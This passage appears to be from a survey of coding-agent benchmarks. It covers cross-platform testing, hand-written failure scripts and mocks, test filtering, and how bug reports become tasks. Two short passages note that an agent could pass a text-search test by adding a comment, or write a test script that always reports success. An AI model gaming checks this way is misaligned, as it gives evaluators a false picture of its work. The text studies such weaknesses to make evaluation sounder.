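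Even those two drops may not be due to Windows, because the bugs, the mix of languages and the scaffold all changed along with the operating system. In the researchers' analysis of failed attempts, agents on Windows more often failed to run the code or reproduce the bug, and less often wrote a faulty repair. Many of the repairs were simple, such as changing a path from Linux to Windows format. A language model sorted the failures into categories, and its proportions differed from human labels by up to 20%, so the failure comparison is approximate.

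Windows results can also be hard to compare with each other. Microsoft reports that some SWE-bench-Live tasks stop working over time and suggests running the gold patch three times to find them. Testers may then calculate the repair rate over only the tasks that still work on their own machine, so two rates may cover different sets of tasks.

*OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each patch on both Linux and Windows. Its 140 tasks, drawn from 111 projects, were not based on bug reports. To create them, the researchers ran each project's tests on both systems and removed code that ran on only one of them. An agent had to restore the missing code without breaking the project on the other system. The missing code was for Linux in 91 tasks and for Windows in 49.

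With Claude Code as the scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced patches that passed the Linux tests in 50 of the 91 Linux tasks (54.9%). Only 22 of these patches (24.2% of the 91 tasks) also passed on Windows, so an evaluation on Linux alone would have reported more than twice the success rate. The other 28 had no confirmed pass on Windows, whatever the reason, which does not necessarily mean they broke anything there. Still, a Linux test suite can't run code that exists only in the Windows version, so an agent can break that code unnoticed.

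The best scores for patches that passed on both systems were 26.4% on the Linux tasks and 20.4% on the Windows tasks. Jin and colleagues caution that this difference, too, combines the effects of the tasks, models and scaffolds.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the same agent repairing the same bugs on Linux and Windows. One looks feasible, since Win-agent runs in containers on both systems, and a bug that occurs on both, such as the one in pyreverse, could serve as a task on each. Any difference in the repair rate would then come from the environment, not the choice of bugs.

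### Phones and Macs

For Android, *AppEval* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went further than *MobileDev-Bench* and ran every test in an installed app on a device or emulator. It accepted a task only if the faulty app built, installed and launched, then failed the test's check of its behaviour. A phone going offline or an app crashing too early did not count as evidence of the bug. Five agents solved between 22.0% and 90.5% of the 200 tasks, compared with at most 5.69% in *MobileDev-Bench*.

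This gap is weak evidence of the value of testing on a phone, because the tasks are so different. Half of the reference fixes in *AppEval* change no more than two lines, and the researchers planted some of the bugs. The average fix in *MobileDev-Bench* changes about 335 lines across 13 files, and its models followed a fixed procedure instead of choosing their own steps. *AppEval* also prints scores for iOS and HarmonyOS, Huawei's mobile system, but marks them as synthetic placeholders, so nobody should cite them as results.

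Coding agents remain largely untested on bugs specific to Apple's systems. Li and colleagues wanted to include macOS and iOS but found no public image with a command line, which they attribute mainly to Apple's policy. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) uses a large codebase in Swift and Objective-C, the main languages for iPhone apps, but its tasks involve adding features rather than fixing bugs.

*MacAgentBench* (2026) shows that the technical obstacles to testing agents on macOS are manageable. It runs macOS as a virtual machine inside a Docker container, which starts in 30 seconds and needs about 1 GB of extra disk space per copy. An earlier benchmark, macOSWorld, used rented Apple computers that took 15 minutes to reset for each task. *MacAgentBench* has 676 tasks across 25 applications, but they test general use of a Mac desktop rather than the repair of reported bugs.

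## Hand-written test scripts and mocks for bugs that have no usable test

A bug that occurs on any Linux machine can still be hard to use in a benchmark if no test shows it. Developers often merge fixes without tests. In *AGENTBUG-SMITH*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) found that only 47.11% of the issues they studied from projects that build AI agents had a fix that came with a test, which matches 106 of the 225 issues in their main experiment. SWE-bench leaves out any issue without a test. To keep such an issue, a benchmark's makers have to write their own fail-to-pass test, called a failure-triggering script.

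Other bugs appear only when a program communicates with a service outside its container, such as a payment service, a search tool or a hosted language model. Calling the real service from a test may cost money and often requires a secret key. Its responses can also differ from day to day, and the company may have retired the model mentioned in the bug report. So even a test the developers wrote may not work in a benchmark.

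Software for AI agents has both problems. Two benchmarks built around failure-triggering scripts, AgentIssue-Bench and Live-Harness-Bench, therefore ask a coding agent to repair the code of other agents. (The "harness" in the second name means the scaffold around a language model, not the evaluation harness that grades patches.)

Agent software often has few tests of its own. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used agent systems, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. On average, the existing tests ran only 44.27% of the lines that depend on a model's output, and they detected 33.60% of the small faults the researchers planted in those lines. The share of these lines tested ranged from 5.39% in RD-Agent to 92.83% in Kimi Code, so good tests for agent software are possible. Writing them is laborious because each test has to put the program into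 a realistic state before the line being tested can run.

### Mocks, stubs and recorded responses

A mock stands in for a real component and returns prepared answers. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three parts of a test that uses a mock. The mock object takes the component's place. Its stubs determine what it returns, or which error it raises, when the program calls it. Mock assertions then check how the program used the object, for example how many times the program called it and with which values.

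One example is a program that charges a bank card and may try up to three times if the bank doesn't respond. The test replaces the bank with a mock object, and a stub makes the first request time out and the second succeed. A correct program stops after the second request, but a faulty version sends a third. The faulty version still reports that the payment went through, so a test that checks only the result will pass. The mock assertion requires exactly two requests, so it catches the fault.

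A recorded response is a stub copied from a real exchange. Someone runs the program once with the real service, saves the answers, and has the mock replay them. This avoids guessing what the service would return, but the service has to be working during recording. Ning and colleagues cite a study by Spadini and colleagues in which 83% of the tests with mocks had them because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Recording is even harder for an old bug report because the provider may have changed its service since. If so, the test writer has to reconstruct the answer from the report and any surviving documentation.

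Mocks also remove the randomness of language models, since a prepared reply is the same on every run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses them for this purpose in several case studies but does not measure how much time they save or how many errors they prevent.

### How AgentIssue-Bench turned 201 issues into 50 tasks

AgentIssue-Bench was the first benchmark of this kind. Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?*, started from 16 popular agent systems on GitHub. One of these was SWE-agent, which is also one of the coding agents they later tested. They collected 201 issues that developers had closed with a fix, choosing reports that were clear and described a single problem. They then tried to reproduce each issue in three steps:

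1. They set up the system at the base commit and wrote a script by hand, following the report. If they could not observe the behaviour that the user described, they dropped the issue.
2. They ran the same script on the fixed version and dropped the issue if the script still failed.
3. They repeated both steps three times and dropped the issue if the results varied.

Fifty issues remained. The process took about 500 person-hours, or ten hours per finished task, including building Docker environments and configuring the agent systems.

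Rahardja and colleagues give four reasons why most of the other issues failed. Language models produced different output from run to run, which made problems such as errors in an agent's workflow hard to reproduce. Outside tools, libraries or model providers had changed since the report. Some reports left out details or steps needed to trigger the bug. Some systems could not be set up properly, so they failed differently from how the report described. The researchers do not say how many of the 151 lost issues fell under each reason. Mocks could help with varying model output and changed services, but only if somebody knows what the original service returned.

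Running a script three times catches only fairly unreliable scripts. If a script gives the wrong result on the fixed version one time in ten, all three runs will still give the right result about 73% of the time. A correct patch would then fail in roughly one evaluation out of ten.

The losses were also uneven. The table below combines the researchers' percentages for the 201 issues with their task counts.

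| Type of issue | Collected | Became tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility with model providers | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Model operation (access, output, prompts) | 64 | 11 | 17% |
| Tools | 37 | 9 | 24% |
| Memory | 29 | 8 | 28% |
| General utilities (logging, files, interface) | 42 | 14 | 33% |
| Workflow | 14 | 6 | 43% |

The issues most closely tied to the language model were the most likely to be excluded. Workflow issues were kept surprisingly often, given that the researchers single them out as hard to reproduce, but there were only 14 of them.

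This could make the benchmark easier than the original collection, because the tested agents between them correctly fixed 8 of the 14 utility issues but only 7 of the other 36. The effect seems small, since weighting each type by its share of the original 201 issues lowers the proportion solved by at least one agent from 30% to about 27%. This estimate assumes that the lost issues were no harder than the surviving ones of the same type, so it may overstate how many the agents would have solved.

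### AgentBug-Smith's rules for mocks

Cheng and colleagues, who include three of AgentIssue-Bench's makers, automated this work in September 2026. Their system, AgentBug-Smith, uses language models to find suitable issues, build a Docker image for each and write a script that triggers the failure.

A program normally calls a model provider through a client library, which sends requests and receives replies. Many of these libraries can read the provider's address from an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program. AgentBug-Smith sets such variables in the container so that calls to the provider go to a local stand-in, without changing the agent system's own code.

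The scripts may mock only the model client or the network connection. Everything between that boundary and the reported failure must be the project's real code, and a script may never mock the function under test. A script is successful if it fails at the base commit in the way the report describes and passes on the fixed version. Otherwise, the language model revises the script and tries again, and can also change the Docker image.

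One issue from AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, shows why the image sometimes has to change too. A user reported that the agent crashed when it lost its connection to a monitoring program called Studio. The developers changed the code to log the problem and carry on, but added no test. AgentBug-Smith's first 25 attempts at a script failed on both the buggy and the repaired code. Python was loading an installed copy of AgentScope instead of the repaired one, and the script had replaced a logging function in the wrong place. The successful attempt corrected the installation, simulated a failed network request, and checked that the agent still finished its reply. This is a good use of a mock because the script checks what the user cared about and leaves the developer free to handle the error in different ways.

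AgentBug-Smith reproduced up to 63 of the 225 issues (28.00%). The better of two general-purpose systems, SWE-Factory, managed at most 31 (13.78%), while SWE-bench-Live's system never managed more than 6. The difference comes almost entirely from issues without a test:

| Model | SWE-Factory, all with developers' tests | AgentBug-Smith, with developers' tests | AgentBug-Smith, without |
|---|---|---|---|
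| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31 | 34 | 29 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 19 | 20 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21 | 24 | 21 |

On issues where the developers had supplied a test, AgentBug-Smith was only slightly better than SWE-Factory. It also cost more, at $2.44 per issue compared with $0.31 with DeepSeek-v3.2.

Setting up the environment was a bigger obstacle than writing the script. Of the 162 issues that AgentBug-Smith failed to reproduce with DeepSeek-v3.2, 128 failed because of the environment alone, most often because a dependency would not install. Another 21 failed because of the script alone, and 13 had problems with both.

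The three models together reproduced 75 different issues. Cheng and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and judged that 74 (98.67%) showed the reported failure. This is strong evidence that the scripts test the right bug. However, AgentBug-Smith runs each script only on the faulty code and on the code with the developers' fix (the gold patch), so it is unknown whether the scripts would accept a different correct fix.

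### A mock that rejects a correct fix

Consider an invented assistant that summarises documents. Its model client has three methods: `ask` returns the first part of the model's reply, `stream` returns all the parts in order, and `ask_in_full` returns the complete reply as one text. A user reports that long summaries stop in the middle of a sentence. The developers fix this by joining the parts:

```
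 def summarise(text, client):
-    return client.ask(text)
+    return "".join(client.stream(text))
```

They add no test, so a benchmark maker writes a script with a mock client:

```
class FakeClient:
    def ask(self, text):
        return "The meeting "
    def stream(self, text):
        return ["The meeting ", "moved to Friday."]

def test_long_reply():
    result = summarise("minutes", FakeClient())
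    assert result == "The meeting moved to Friday."
```

The script fails on the faulty code, which returns only "The meeting ", and passes with the gold patch. It gives the same result on every run. It follows AgentBug-Smith's rules because it replaces only the model client and runs the real `summarise`.

Now a coding agent fixes the bug with `return client.ask_in_full(text)`. This fix is simpler than the gold patch and works with the real client. But the mock has no such method, so Python stops with the error `'FakeClient' object has no attribute 'ask_in_full'` and the agent fails the task.

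A more permissive mock would not help. Python's standard `Mock` object accepts a call to any method, but it returns another `Mock` object unless the test writer has set a return value. The comparison with the expected sentence then fails, and the log looks as if the agent had returned the wrong summary.

It is usually safer to replace the service at the network connection. A local server that imitates the provider can answer the real client, whichever method the agent calls. The server still has to support the different requests those methods send, not only the one in the gold patch. As a further safeguard, the benchmark maker can write a second correct fix in a different style and run the script on it before accepting the task. Neither AgentIssue-Bench's procedure nor AgentBug-Smith's includes this step.

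Mock assertions can also reject a good fix, because they check how the program does its work. Cheng and colleagues describe an issue in which a toolkit left out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) when it requested structured output. The script intercepts the call to the model and checks whether the `system_prompt` argument, which the gold patch adds, is set. If an agent instead put the same instructions at the start of the message list, the model might behave as the user wanted, but the check would still fail. It is debatable whether that fix would be correct, since other parts of the toolkit may rely on the argument. The report alone may not settle the question, but the script requires the developers' design.

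### A mock that hides the bug

The opposite mistake is to replace the faulty function itself. Here is an extreme version for the same assistant:

```
def test_long_reply():
    answer = "The meeting moved to Friday."
    with patch("assistant.summarise", return_value=answer):
        result = assistant.summarise("minutes", client=None)
    assert result == answer
```

While the test runs, `patch` replaces `summarise` with a mock that returns the expected sentence. The real function never runs, so the test passes no matter how badly `summarise` is written. Benchmark makers will notice this particular mistake because the script also passes at the base commit, so it doesn't reproduce the bug.

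A mock is more dangerous when it hides only part of a bug. Suppose a saved summary was incomplete because `summarise` cut off the reply and `save` dropped the last line. A script that mocks `save` will fail at the base commit because of the fault in `summarise`, and it will pass with a gold patch that repairs both functions. It will also pass if an agent repairs only `summarise`, although the user's summary would still lack its last line.

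AgentBug-Smith's ban on mocking the function under test should prevent this if the script's writer knows which functions matter. But a mock of an external service can also hide a bug by accepting requests that the real service would reject. Rahardja and colleagues describe an issue in which an agent system sent a setting called `stop` to language models that don't support it. A mock that accepts any setting would never show the problem. The mock has to reject `stop` for those models, so its writer needs to know the provider's rules at the time of the report.

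Language models are not yet reliable at such details. Ning and colleagues took 165 sets of Java and Python tests, removed the mocks and asked six models, including GPT-5.5, and three coding agents to fill them in. The agents' Java tests ran much more often than those of models working alone, because an agent can run its test and correct the errors. But the agents' mocks were no closer to the reference mocks and no better at detecting faults in how the program used its dependencies. Given more time, the agents produced somewhat more tests that ran, but their mocks were no more faithful.

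The models were better at choosing what to replace than at deciding what the replacement should return or which values to check. These comparisons are somewhat strict because each task has only one reference test, so a different but reasonable mock can count as a deviation. The fault-detection results are stronger evidence, because a mock that misses incorrect calls makes a test worse however it is written.

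Mocks may become more common even in tests that come with a fix. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. It did not examine how many of those mocks were unnecessary or harmful. Still, benchmark makers who use recent pull requests will probably have to check more mocks than before.

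### Scripts written with the gold patch in view

AgentBug-Smith gives the gold patch to the language model that writes the script. The patch shows which functions contain the bug, so the model can avoid mocking them. It also makes it easier to write a script that passes on the fixed version. However, the script may check for details that the developers happened to choose, such as the `stream` method in the invented example.

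The AgentIssue-Bench team wrote its test scripts from the bug reports, then ran them on the fixed version. But the team had already used the developers' patches to sort the issues into types, so the script writers may have known the fixes and been tempted to fit the tests to them. Developers who write a test alongside their own fix face the same temptation.

The most extreme case is a test that only checks whether the source code contains the gold patch's wording. *SWE-Bench 5G* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests for 142 of its 210 tasks, which come from software that runs mobile phone networks. Many of this software's functions need a live network connection, a database and messages from other components before they can run, and the researchers wanted to avoid building complex mocks. The tests for the other 68 tasks run the faulty function.

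In one task, the program crashes because it uses a value called `GNbId` without checking whether it is empty, which the Go programming language calls `nil`. The test searches the source file for the text `GNbId != nil`. An agent could instead write this:

```
if targetRanNodeID.GNbId == nil {
    return
}
```

Returning early when a value is missing is common in Go and would prevent the crash, but the test would reject this fix because it contains `==` instead of `!=`. An agent could also pass the test by adding the comment `// GNbId != nil` and changing nothing else.

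Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on SWE-Bench 5G, at 30.0%. Chen and colleagues classify 80 of its 147 failures as incomplete fixes, which repair only part of the bug. Some of these may be complete fixes that were written differently, but the paper breaks down its main results by type of bug, not type of test, so we can't tell how many.

The agents also had up to five attempts and received error messages from failed tests between attempts. If those tests included the text searches, the agents may have learned from the messages what to write. The 30.0% could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of bug fixing, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

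A safer method is to write the script from the report alone and use the gold patch only to test the script. If the script needs a name or value that appears only in the patch, the benchmark maker can add that detail to the task description or rewrite the check. This takes more time, and some reports are too vague for it to work.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and correct if people also judge that it makes the program behave the same as the gold patch does, even if the code looks different. Both agent benchmarks report the rates of plausible and correct patches.

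| Benchmark | Scaffold and model | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentIssue-Bench, first version | Agentless, GPT-4o | 18.67% | 6.00% |
| | Agentless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.67% | 8.67% |
| | AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o | 12.67% | 4.67% |
| | AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.33% | 12.67% |
| | SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 5.33% | 3.33% |
| | SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Live-Harness-Bench | mini-SWE-agent, GPT-4.1-mini | 19.50% | 9.00% |
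| | OpenHands, GPT-4.1-mini | 17.50% | 8.50% |
| | AutoCodeRover, GPT-4.1-mini | 6.00% | 3.50% |

Agentless with GPT-4o had the highest plausible rate on AgentIssue-Bench, but two thirds of those plausible patches were wrong. By human judgement, Agentless produced more correct patches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.67%) than with GPT-4o (6.00%). These rates correspond to only 13 and 9 correct patches out of 150, since each agent tried the 50 tasks three times.

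One reason for the gap is that a failure-triggering script checks only the reported bug. Rahardja et al. and Cheng et al. both count a patch as plausible if it passes the script. Neither team uses pass-to-pass tests, although SWE-bench does. Adding them would help less in agent software than elsewhere because the existing tests cover so little of the code.

People inspect only the patches that pass the script, so they can catch wrong patches that it accepted but not correct ones that it rejected. They would never see the repair with `ask_in_full`. If a script rejects correct fixes, both rates are too low.

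Whether a patch counts as correct also depends on how strictly people compare it with the gold patch. In Live-Harness-Bench, gold patches change about 203 lines in 3.8 files on average, and they may include changes that the user never asked for. A patch that solves the user's problem without these changes could count as incorrect. Cheng and colleagues report how well two people agreed when sorting the issues, but not when judging patches.

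A second experiment by the same researchers suggests that these judgements or the test conditions varied. They set aside 79 of the 200 tasks to test whether written repair advice would help mini-SWE-agent. Without the advice, 28 of its patches (35.44%) were plausible and one (1.27%) was correct. In the main experiment, it had 39 plausible and 18 correct patches on all 200 tasks. If both results came from the same run, the remaining 121 tasks would have 11 plausible patches and 17 correct ones, which is impossible because every correct patch is also plausible.

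So the two results must come from different runs or different methods of judging. An example from the second experiment mentions an AI judge, while people judged the main one, which might explain some of the difference. With the advice, the number of correct patches rose from one to six. That may be a real improvement, but it is hard to interpret because the starting figure is so much lower than in the main experiment.

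Both research teams conclude that coding agents are much worse at repairing agent software than other software, but part of the gap arises because they compare different measures. Rahardja and colleagues compare correct rates of 3.33% to 12.67% with SWE-bench rates of 23.20% to 50.80% on ordinary software, although only the correct rates involve a human check. AgentIssue-Bench's plausible rates, which range from 5.33% to 18.67%, are more comparable to the SWE-bench rates. Cheng and colleagues likewise compare 9.00% with 40.67% on SWE-bench Verified, where 19.50% would be a better match. The gap remains large with these closer comparisons, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

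These results also come from old or small models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini is a low-cost model from 2025. Nobody appears to have published results on either benchmark with a current leading model. *SelfHeal* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but only on its own collection of agent bugs. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen a great deal since the models in the table came out, so current agents would probably score far higher than the table shows.

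### Why AgentIssue-Bench's results changed

In the first version of the AgentIssue-Bench paper, dated 27 May 2025, Rahardja and colleagues reported that agents correctly resolved between 3.33% and 12.67% of the tasks. They changed the range to between 0.67% and 4.67% in the revision of 24 October 2025, and gave the same range in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference.

All three abstracts describe 201 issues, 50 tasks and 500 person-hours, so a smaller number of tasks doesn't explain the drop. With 50 tasks and three runs, 0.67% is one correct patch out of 150, 4.67% is seven, and the first version's best result, 12.67%, is 19. The abstracts give no reason for the change, but the researchers may have rerun the agents, corrected some scripts or judged the patches more strictly.

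Cheng and colleagues cite the same conference paper but give different figures, describing AgentIssue-Bench as having 43 bugs that took 150 hours to reproduce. The project's own page, *AGENTISSUE-BENCH* (2025), still lists 50 tasks. Cheng and colleagues exclude general utility issues from their own benchmark, but removing the 14 utility tasks from AgentIssue-Bench would leave 36, not 43. Seven tasks may have stopped working after a provider or tool changed, but this would not explain why the hours fell from 500 to 150. Cheng and colleagues do not comment on either number.

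Outsiders could investigate at least the drop in the repair rate. The project page has a stored Docker image for each task and the patches that the agents wrote with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could run the current scripts on those patches and compare the results with the plausible rates from May 2025. If the rates match, the scripts probably did not cause the drop, and new runs or stricter human judgement are more likely causes. Until then, anyone who cites a result from AgentIssue-Bench should say which version it comes from, since the best correct rate is almost three times as high in one version as in the other.

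## Which bug reports become benchmark tasks and which are dropped

Most benchmark makers drop bug reports that have no test, because writing a script to replace the missing test takes hours. They also drop reports whose software they can't install or whose tests give inconsistent results. A repair rate therefore covers only the bugs that somebody managed to reproduce and test, which tend to come from popular projects that are easy to install and have good tests.

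### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 of the most downloaded Python packages. A pull request became a candidate if the maintainers had merged it, its text said it resolved an issue (for example, "fixes #24"), and it changed a file with a word such as "test" in its path. Only 11,407 (12%) met all three conditions.

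Most of the pull requests dropped in this first step had little to do with bugs. Many added features or tidied up code without answering any report, so the 2.5% that SWE-bench kept is a share of pull requests rather than bug reports. The next step matters more, because every candidate had a report, an accepted fix and a changed test file, but only one in five became a task.

| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | Tasks | Share of candidates kept |
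|---|---|---|---|---|
| requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 52% |
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 30% |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 20% |
| astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 9% |
| pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 7% |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20% |

Installing the software and running the tests removed about half of the candidates, which would leave some 5,700. Roughly 3,400 more were dropped because either no test changed from failing to passing or the log from before the fix contained a Python error for using a nonexistent name. Such an error often means that the tests call a function that the gold patch introduces, and an agent can't guess what the developers named it. At least one such case, the pyreverse task pylint-4551, got through this filter.

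These losses changed the mix of projects. Django supplied 18% of the pull requests, 25% of the candidates and 37% of the tasks, so a model that handles Django code well has an advantage. Difficult installation can't be the only cause of the losses, since pylint, which is pure Python, lost more of its candidates than astropy, which includes compiled C code.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, followed much the same procedure on a far larger scale, in 20 programming languages:

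| Condition | Pull requests left | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Resolves an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Project has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 72% |
| Software runs and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% |
| Three runs give the same results | 32,079 | 97% |

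Again, the largest loss among serious candidates came when the researchers tried to run the software. Flaky tests eliminated only 3% of the candidates left by that stage.

Many of the dropped reports were probably recoverable. To save money, the researchers gave their setup agent only one attempt per project, and it succeeded in about 20% of them. On 103 tasks that already had a working setup, the agent with its best settings found the same fail-to-pass tests as the existing setup in 27% of cases on the first attempt and in 63% within ten attempts. Typical problems were the wrong version of a compiler or language, a missing system library, or a private package server that required a password.

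The method also excludes bugs in systems that need a separate database or several services running together, because it puts each project in a single container. It works out the setup from the most recent task in each project and reuses it for the older ones, which probably excludes more old bugs than new ones.

The requirement for a linked issue removed over 90% of the pull requests with tests. To get around it, the researchers made another 120,000 tasks from pull requests without an issue and had a language model write the missing reports. The model was given the fix, so its reports can reveal part of it. Another model checked 509 such reports and found that 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution.

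### How agents build environments

SWE-bench uses installation instructions written by hand for each release of each project. Newer benchmarks use agents to do this work, so they can cover thousands of projects.

*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the setup work among four agents. The first reads the project's configuration files and installation guide. The second writes a Dockerfile, and the third writes a script that runs the tests for the issue. The fourth builds the image, applies the gold patch and runs the script. If anything fails, it reads the error messages and sends the responsible agent corrections. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agents reach a limit. SWE-Factory also stores each successful setup as a possible starting point for issues from nearby versions of the same project.

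*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SWE-bench-Live, instead uses an agent that works inside a running container. The agent picks a base image, runs installation commands and responds to their output. A second agent then runs the tests, and if they pass, the system saves the container as an image. The package index lists only releases from before the base commit, as in *TimeMachine-bench*.

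Setup is hard for agents because a mistake may not cause an error until much later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was installing DataHub, a program with parts in Java, Python and JavaScript. Its seventh command installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript, and reported success. At the fourteenth command, the web interface failed to start because that version of Node lacks an old hashing method the interface needs. An agent that reconsiders only its last command won't find the cause, and starting over would discard the earlier steps that worked.

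HerAgent groups the commands into stages and saves a snapshot after each one, so it can return to the snapshot before the faulty stage. Its largest gains over earlier agents raised the share of working setups from 52.0% to 85.0% on one collection of projects and from 46.3% to 70.4% on another.

Once the software runs, the benchmark still needs a verdict for each test. Pytest, a common Python test program, prints a line with "PASSED" or "FAILED" and the test's name if the tester adds the option `-rA`. Other test programs have other formats, so an agent usually has to write a parser, a small program that turns the output into a list of results. SWE-Factory avoids this by using the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops:

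```
python -m pytest tests/test_funcs.py
rc=$?
echo "OMNIGRIL_EXIT_CODE=$rc"
```

In SWE-Factory, an exit code of zero means that all the tests passed. Guo and colleagues read 2,085 logs themselves, and their results always matched the exit code. But a single exit code covers the whole run. If an unrelated test in the same file fails even with the gold patch, SWE-Factory can't accept the issue unless its script leaves that test out, whereas SWE-bench would ignore the test.

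The exit code also doesn't show whether a test failed or never started. In a check against human labels, 8% of the issues SWE-Factory accepted were wrongly accepted because a missing function or library had kept the tests from running before the fix. Guo and colleagues recommend removing these cases, as SWE-bench tries to do. SWE-bench-Live counts an error before the fix as a failure, so it can include such tasks.

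An agent that writes its own test script can write one that always reports success. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses another agent to check the logs for hardcoded exit codes.

All this work happens before the tested agent starts, so the repair rate doesn't measure it. In an earlier benchmark, GitTaskBench, agents had to set up the software themselves and failed to do so in 65% of cases, according to Li and colleagues, who developed the current version of SWE-bench-Live's builder.

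### Five ways of building, compared

Three other benchmarks set up their environments differently. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of SWE-rebench V2, used a language model that read selected files and wrote an installation recipe, without exploring the project as an agent would. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) started an agent in a plain Ubuntu container and turned its successful commands into a Dockerfile. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) generated Dockerfiles automatically from configuration files, then used 30 experts to repair the failures.

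| Benchmark | Method | Share that worked | Condition for a valid task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Factory | Four agents in a loop | 269 of 671 issues (40%) | Test script fails before the gold patch and succeeds after it |
| SWE-bench-Live | One agent builds, another checks | 528 of 693 Python issues built (76%), 100 became tasks | A test goes from failure or error to passing, with the same results in repeated runs |
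| SWE-rebench | Model writes up to three recipes and corrects them from error logs | At least one task in 31% of projects | At least one of the pull request's tests fails before the fix, and all tests that failed or passed before it pass afterwards |
| BeyondSWE | Agent builds, commands become a Dockerfile | About 14% to 27% of candidates, depending on the type of task | Expected results in five runs, then review by people |
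| SWE-Compass | Automatic Dockerfiles, then 30 experts | About 2% at first, 8% after repair | Project's own tests run and give the expected results before and after the fix |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which builder is best. SWE-rebench's 31% is the share of projects that produced at least one working task. SWE-Factory's 40% is the share of issues that became valid tasks, but the issues came from only 12 projects. SWE-bench-Live's 76% includes any software that runs, even if no test shows the bug.

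The SWE-bench-Live figures also show that a better builder would keep more of the reports, but not all. Li and colleagues started with 1,200 Python issues, and a language model rejected 507 because it judged their descriptions unreliable. The builder failed to produce a working environment for another 165. The largest proportional loss came at the next step, because 428 of the 528 working environments had no test that changed from failing to passing. In Go, 138 of 700 issues became tasks, more than twice the proportion in Python.

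SWE-Compass's 2%, far below the other rates, is the result of a single automatic build in which no human or agent read the error messages. Experts then read the build logs, fixed problems such as missing libraries and version conflicts, and tried again. About 50,000 pull requests eventually yielded about 4,000 working images, so roughly three in four of those images needed human help. The benchmark's 2,000 tasks also include work other than bug fixing.

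Costs are just as hard to compare. Guo and colleagues report $0.045 per task with GPT-4.1-mini. SWE-rebench V2 needed about $0.09 of model use per project, plus 26,400 hours of computing to build and check the images. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 to make 45,320 environments from about 572,000 pull requests, or almost $20 per environment. Model fees are evidently a small part of the cost of building environments at this scale.

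### How selection changes the repair rate

Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks under the same settings. It resolved 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. They suspect that agents have become too closely adapted to SWE-bench.

But the choice of tasks could explain much of the gap. According to BeyondSWE's comparison of benchmarks, the average gold patch changes about 12 lines in 1.3 files in Verified, and 103 lines in 3.3 files in the first release of SWE-bench-Live. The agent solved 48% of the tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those with more than 100 lines or at least three files. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) also describes a further round of selection for Verified, in which software engineers removed vague issues and overly strict tests.

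Zhang and colleagues also compared results within SWE-bench-Live. The agent resolved 22.96% of 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of 1,103 tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were smaller on average. This fits their suspicion, but the four-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about three points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Some filters select directly by size. SWE-rebench, for example, excludes pull requests that change more than 15 files. This helps avoid sprawling changes that fix several things at once, but it also removes the repairs that agents find hardest.

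### Limits on the repair rate over all reports

It is possible to calculate how much the dropped reports could matter. Suppose that a benchmark's makers keep a share *r* of the reports they collected, and that an agent repairs a share *q* of those. Let *d* be the share of the dropped reports that the agent would have repaired. Its repair rate over all the reports is then:

```
rate = r × q + (1 − r) × d
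```

Nobody has measured *d*, but it is between 0 and 1, so the rate is between *rq* and *rq* + (1 − *r*).

AgentIssue-Bench kept 50 of 201 issues, or about 25%. In the first version of the paper, the best agent correctly repaired 12.67% of the tasks. Its repair rate across all 201 issues could therefore be anywhere from about 3%, if it failed on every dropped issue, to about 78%, if it repaired them all. With the best rate from the revised paper, 4.67%, the limits are about 1% and 76%.

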